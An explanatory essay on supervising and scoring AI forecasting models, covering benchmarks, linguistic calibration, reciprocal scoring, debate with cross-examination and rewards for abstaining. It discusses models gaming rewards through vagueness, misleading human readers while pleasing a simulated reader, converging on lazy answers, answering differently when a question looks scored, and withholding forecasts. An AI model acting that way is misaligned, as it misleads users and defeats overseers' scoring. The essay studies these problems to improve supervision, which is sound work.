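A supervisor can give a model questions with a fixed event and deadline, then score the answers when the deadline passes. The instructions in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for testing and training forecasting models, warn the model that "Both overconfidence and reflexive hedging cost you." Questions that have already resolved give faster results, provided the model has had no access to the outcomes. *Forecast-Dojo* tells the model to treat the forecast date as today and not to rely on any memory of the outcome. But an instruction cannot remove what a model learned in training, so questions about future events give a cleaner test.

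Training requires far more questions than the roughly 500 in the IARPA tournament, so researchers have begun using models to write and check them. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) gives its checking model a coin toss as an example of a bad question, because research cannot improve the forecast, and a contested election as an example of a good one. A test made up of coin tosses could not detect noncommittal answers, because a model that always forecasts 50 percent would get the best expected score.

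*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a model with 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, that became competitive with much larger models after training on resolved questions. The instructions for testing models include the scoring rule, which gives −1.25 for a wrong answer with 50 percent confidence. This rule equals the reward used by Damani and colleagues minus one point.

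Forecasting models have improved quickly. *Foresight Arena* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which GPT-4 did not do significantly better in a live tournament than forecasting 50 percent on every question. Since 2024, the forecasting platform Metaculus has compared a team of the ten best AI systems with a team of professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the AI team's scores. A score of zero would mean that the teams did equally well.

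| Season | AI team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was much too small to distinguish from chance, although this does not prove that the teams were equally good. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI system. A team of all 274 systems scored −12.08, so the close result applies to the best systems rather than typical ones.

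Other contests have had similar results. In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines, for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, its regularly updated set of questions. De Neufville (2026) reports this in *Tetlock Among the Machines* and says he has changed his mind since 2025, when he wrote that the best models could not compete. He works with a company that makes AI forecasters.

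Models can therefore give informative probabilities when a contest requires and scores them. Contest results do not show how the same models would answer an ordinary user who had not asked for a number. Also, many of the best entrants were systems that combined models from several companies.

### The probability a reader takes away

People often want a model to write paragraphs rather than lists of probabilities. A supervisor can still score a paragraph by asking what probabilities a reader would take from it, as Lehner and colleagues did with intelligence reports. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a training method based on this idea. It defines a model as linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make well-calibrated forecasts about related questions.

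The researchers began by collecting many paragraphs that a model had written on the same topic. Another model summarised them, stating each claim with a confidence that reflected how often it appeared. For example, if 90 percent of the paragraphs named the same band in answer to a music question, the summary would express about 90 percent confidence in that band. The researchers then trained the first model to write such summaries itself. This method shows readers how much a model's attempts disagree, which is information that training to give the most common answer discards.

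Next, the model wrote paragraphs about the subjects of quiz questions. A reader used each paragraph to assign probabilities to the possible answers, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave the correct answer.

Vague text does badly under this reward. Suppose a question has four possible answers, and a paragraph says only that each "may" be right. If a reader gives each answer 25 percent, the reward is −1.39 whichever is right. Now suppose a second paragraph gives one answer a 60 percent chance, and the reader divides the rest equally among the other three. The reward is −0.51 if the favoured answer is right and −2.01 if it is not. If 60 percent is accurate, the expected reward is −1.11, which is better than the vague paragraph's −1.39.

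Training involves too many paragraphs for people to read, so Band and colleagues replaced human readers with a small model that imitated a larger model's forecasts. The writing model may then learn to produce text that leads the simulated reader to well-calibrated forecasts but misleads people. To limit this risk, the researchers penalised the writing model for moving too far from its starting point and tested its text on human readers as well as simulated ones. The model, a version of Meta's Llama 2 7B, led readers to better-calibrated forecasts than a version trained only for factual accuracy, and it was at least as accurate. The improvement carried over to science questions and to biographies of 500 people, though the researchers tested the biographies only on simulated readers.

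One of these biographies shows how vagueness can survive this training. The model expressed 75 percent confidence that the Formula 1 designer Rory Byrne had been a chief designer for teams such as Ferrari and McLaren. But it used the word "certain" for the claim that is hardest to check, that he had had "a profound impact on the development of Formula 1 cars". Band and colleagues suspect that less precise claims helped the model after its first stage of training, when it was already more accurate on biographies than the version trained for accuracy.

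Reader bias can also return, because a reader who already knows the answer can give it a high probability after reading an uninformative paragraph, and training would then reward that paragraph. Band and colleagues told their readers to ignore what they already knew, but Mandel doubted that readers of intelligence reports had managed to do this. Models may be especially prone to this bias, since Belem and colleagues found that a model's own beliefs strongly affect how it interprets probability words. A supervisor could reduce the problem by asking the reader for a forecast before and after showing the text, and rewarding the writer only for the improvement.

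### Agreement with other careful forecasters

Some questions, such as how many lives a rejected policy would have saved, will never have an outcome to score forecasts against. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts instead. An organiser recruits people with good forecasting records and divides them into two groups that do not communicate. Forecasters earn more the closer they come to the other group's median forecast. Those who expect the other group to study the question carefully should do best by doing the same.

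Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing may all give the same lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and who win a prize only if their figures match. Serious research would lead each of them to 500 million, but they would also win if all three wrote zero. Three AI models could likewise earn the full reward by answering 50 percent to every question.

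One proposed solution is to include someone whom the others know to be careful. If Anna always does the research, Bob and Charlie can match her answers only by doing it too. This assumes that careful people will reach the same answer.

The researchers tested the method in June 2021 with 1,284 online participants and 17 superforecasters, who predicted what ten quantities, including Covid-19 cases and oil prices, would be at the end of the month. One randomly chosen group could win money for accurate predictions, another for predictions close to the superforecasters', and a control group through a lottery. The table shows median errors in standard deviations from the control group's average, so lower figures are better. The control group's medians are below zero because a few very bad forecasts raised its average error.

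| Group | Error of best estimates | Error of full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Rewarded for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Rewarded for matching the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Rewarding people for matching the superforecasters worked as well for best estimates as rewarding them for accuracy did. It was slightly but significantly worse for the full range of estimates.

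This is encouraging, but *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that participants predicted the judgments of an expert panel, not one another's. The experiment therefore did not test whether two groups would settle on a lazy answer. In a second study, Karger and colleagues asked two teams of a dozen strong forecasters to estimate how US policies would affect deaths from Covid-19. The forecasts converged, but nobody can observe what would have happened under policies that governments did not adopt. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose using the method for long-range scenarios, where it would be just as hard to check whether the agreed forecasts were accurate.

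Shared error is a bigger problem for models than for people. Karger and colleagues consider a forecaster who finds an obscure article and might ignore it, assuming the other group won't have seen it. If each of the 50 people in that group has an independent 10 percent chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is only about 0.5 percent. But 50 copies of one model, running the same searches, might either all find it or all miss it, in which case the chance that they all miss it would be 90 percent. Using models from different companies helps less than it seems to, because they learn from much of the same text.

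The method also penalises a model for being more accurate than the others. If a model correctly estimates a risk at 10 percent but predicts that the others will report 40 percent, it scores highest by reporting 40 percent too. This is a serious drawback for supervising a model that is better than its peers.

### Questioning the answerer

Kent discovered the confusion over "serious possibility" by asking the people who had approved the phrase what they meant. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI developed a stricter kind of questioning for debates in which two opponents defend different answers before a judge who doesn't know the subject. They hoped the honest side could always lead the judge to the flaw in a false argument. They tried this with human debaters on physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts.

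Debaters defending a wrong answer often escaped by being vague. They pretended not to understand questions, or replied with questions of their own. When stricter rules made them defend one small claim at a time, they changed the meanings of their words. For example, a debater might argue that there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7), by saying that three lie "between" 0 and 5 and two "between" 5 and 10. Each claim is defensible by itself, but together they count the number 5 twice.

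Cross-examination prevents this by letting the opponent question a copy of the debater that has not seen the later challenge. The opponent asks the copy whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If 5 is included, the two ranges overlap and the debater cannot add the totals. If it is not, the second range contains only one prime, 7. If copies of the debater give different answers, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction. Human debaters can only approximate this method, for instance by having a teammate wait outside the room, but a developer can run as many copies of a model as needed.

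A supervisor could use the same method on a forecast that a country "may face instability". The supervisor could ask twenty copies of the model whether a week of strikes would count as instability, and what probability they meant by "may". If the copies agreed, the supervisor could score the forecast. If their probabilities ranged from 20 to 80 percent, like those of Kent's colleagues, the supervisor would know that the sentence had no settled meaning. The supervisor could also withhold credit for a claim that the model refused to explain.

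The evidence for cross-examination is thin. The OpenAI researchers found it promising in several examples, but they were still working towards their goal of having judges choose the right answer more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes. They also found that a dishonest debater could escape in another way, by making an argument so long or complicated that neither side could locate the flaw. Researchers have since proposed a form of debate intended to prevent this, but it assumes that small errors in estimated probabilities do not change the result. Even successful questioning establishes only what a claim means, not whether it is true.

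### Where models differ from human forecasters

It is easier to investigate why a model's answer is vague than why a person's is, because a supervisor can ask the model the same question thousands of times without earlier answers affecting later ones. To separate habit from fear of blame in people, a researcher would need two large groups of forecasters. With a model, the supervisor can repeat one question and change only the sentence about whether anyone will score the answer. If the model gives numbers when told it will be scored and writes "may" when told it won't, habit alone doesn't explain its vagueness.

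Thousands of answers from one model are not independent opinions. Damani and colleagues found that averaging several of a model's confidence estimates for the same answer improved calibration only modestly, because the estimates were usually similar. Averaging helped more in the IARPA tournament because the volunteers knew different things.

Models have no careers to protect, so one of the main explanations for vagueness among intelligence analysts does not apply to them directly. But if graders penalise wrong answers and overlook vague ones, a model will learn to be vague, as an analyst might after years of criticism. The pressure on a model may also be stronger, because it is scored on far more questions. Superforecasters averaged 95 questions in the tournament's second year, whereas Damani and colleagues trained their model on 20,000. A scoring flaw that few people would notice can therefore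 shape what a model learns, which is why the loophole for wrong answers given with zero confidence matters.

The hardest thing to establish is whether a model that does well on resolved questions will also do well on unresolved ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats this as an open question for long-range forecasts about loosely defined events, such as the arrival of AI that matches humans across most tasks. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked an AI forecaster a question about 2040 and got an answer of 7 percent. That forecast is clear, but nobody can score it for years, and the forecaster's results on questions about next month are only indirect evidence that the forecast is sound.

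Existing evidence suggests that some of the improvement carries over to questions unlike those in training. Damani and colleagues' model was better calibrated on unfamiliar subjects than the models it was compared with, but its calibration gap was seven times as large there as on the kind of question it had trained on. The model in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning* also became better calibrated outside forecasting. But all these tests used questions with known answers, so they cannot show what a model does when the answer will never be known.

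A model might also learn to answer differently depending on whether a question looks likely to be scored. Precise resolution criteria suggest that somebody will score the answer, so training could produce careful numbers for questions that have them and "may" for users' loosely worded questions. A supervisor could check for this by rewriting resolvable questions in ordinary language, without the criteria, and scoring the answers later. To test long-range forecasts, a developer could train a model only on text written before 2015 and ask it about 2025. Passing both tests would not prove that a model's forecasts for 2040 are reliable, but a model that failed either would be a poor choice for making them.

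### Leaving room for "I don't know"

The reward used by Damani and colleagues gives a model little reason to say "I don't know". That response earns nothing if the grader treats it as a wrong answer with zero confidence. A guess with a 20 percent chance of being right earns 0.04 on average if the model reports 20 percent confidence. Band and colleagues would prefer the guess, since they argue that refusing to answer doesn't tell a reader which claims are plausible or how likely they are. But a patient who reads a diagnosis with 20 percent confidence may remember the diagnosis and forget the number.

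A supervisor could instead give a fixed reward, *r*, for "I don't know". An honest answer gets an average reward of *p*², so the model does better by abstaining whenever *p* is below the square root of *r*.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Model should abstain when its chance of being right is below |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10% |
| 0.09 | 30% |
| 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.64 | 80% |

The right reward for abstaining depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. If the reward is too high, the model will learn to avoid every hard question. Supervisors can watch for this by reporting how often a model abstains and, for yes-or-no forecasts, its Brier score with each abstention counted as 50 percent. Mandel and Barnes treated "could" and "might" in the Canadian analysts' forecasts the same way.

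When a supervisor will never learn the outcome, it cannot reward a model for being right, so nothing offsets the reward for abstaining. The best substitute may be to mix in similar questions that will resolve. Suppose a model answers "I don't know" both when asked whether a government will fall within 20 years and when asked about governments that might fall this year. The supervisor can ask about this year's governments again without allowing that answer. If the model's probabilities turn out to be no better than a constant 50 percent, it probably had no useful forecast to give, but if they are much better, it was withholding one.
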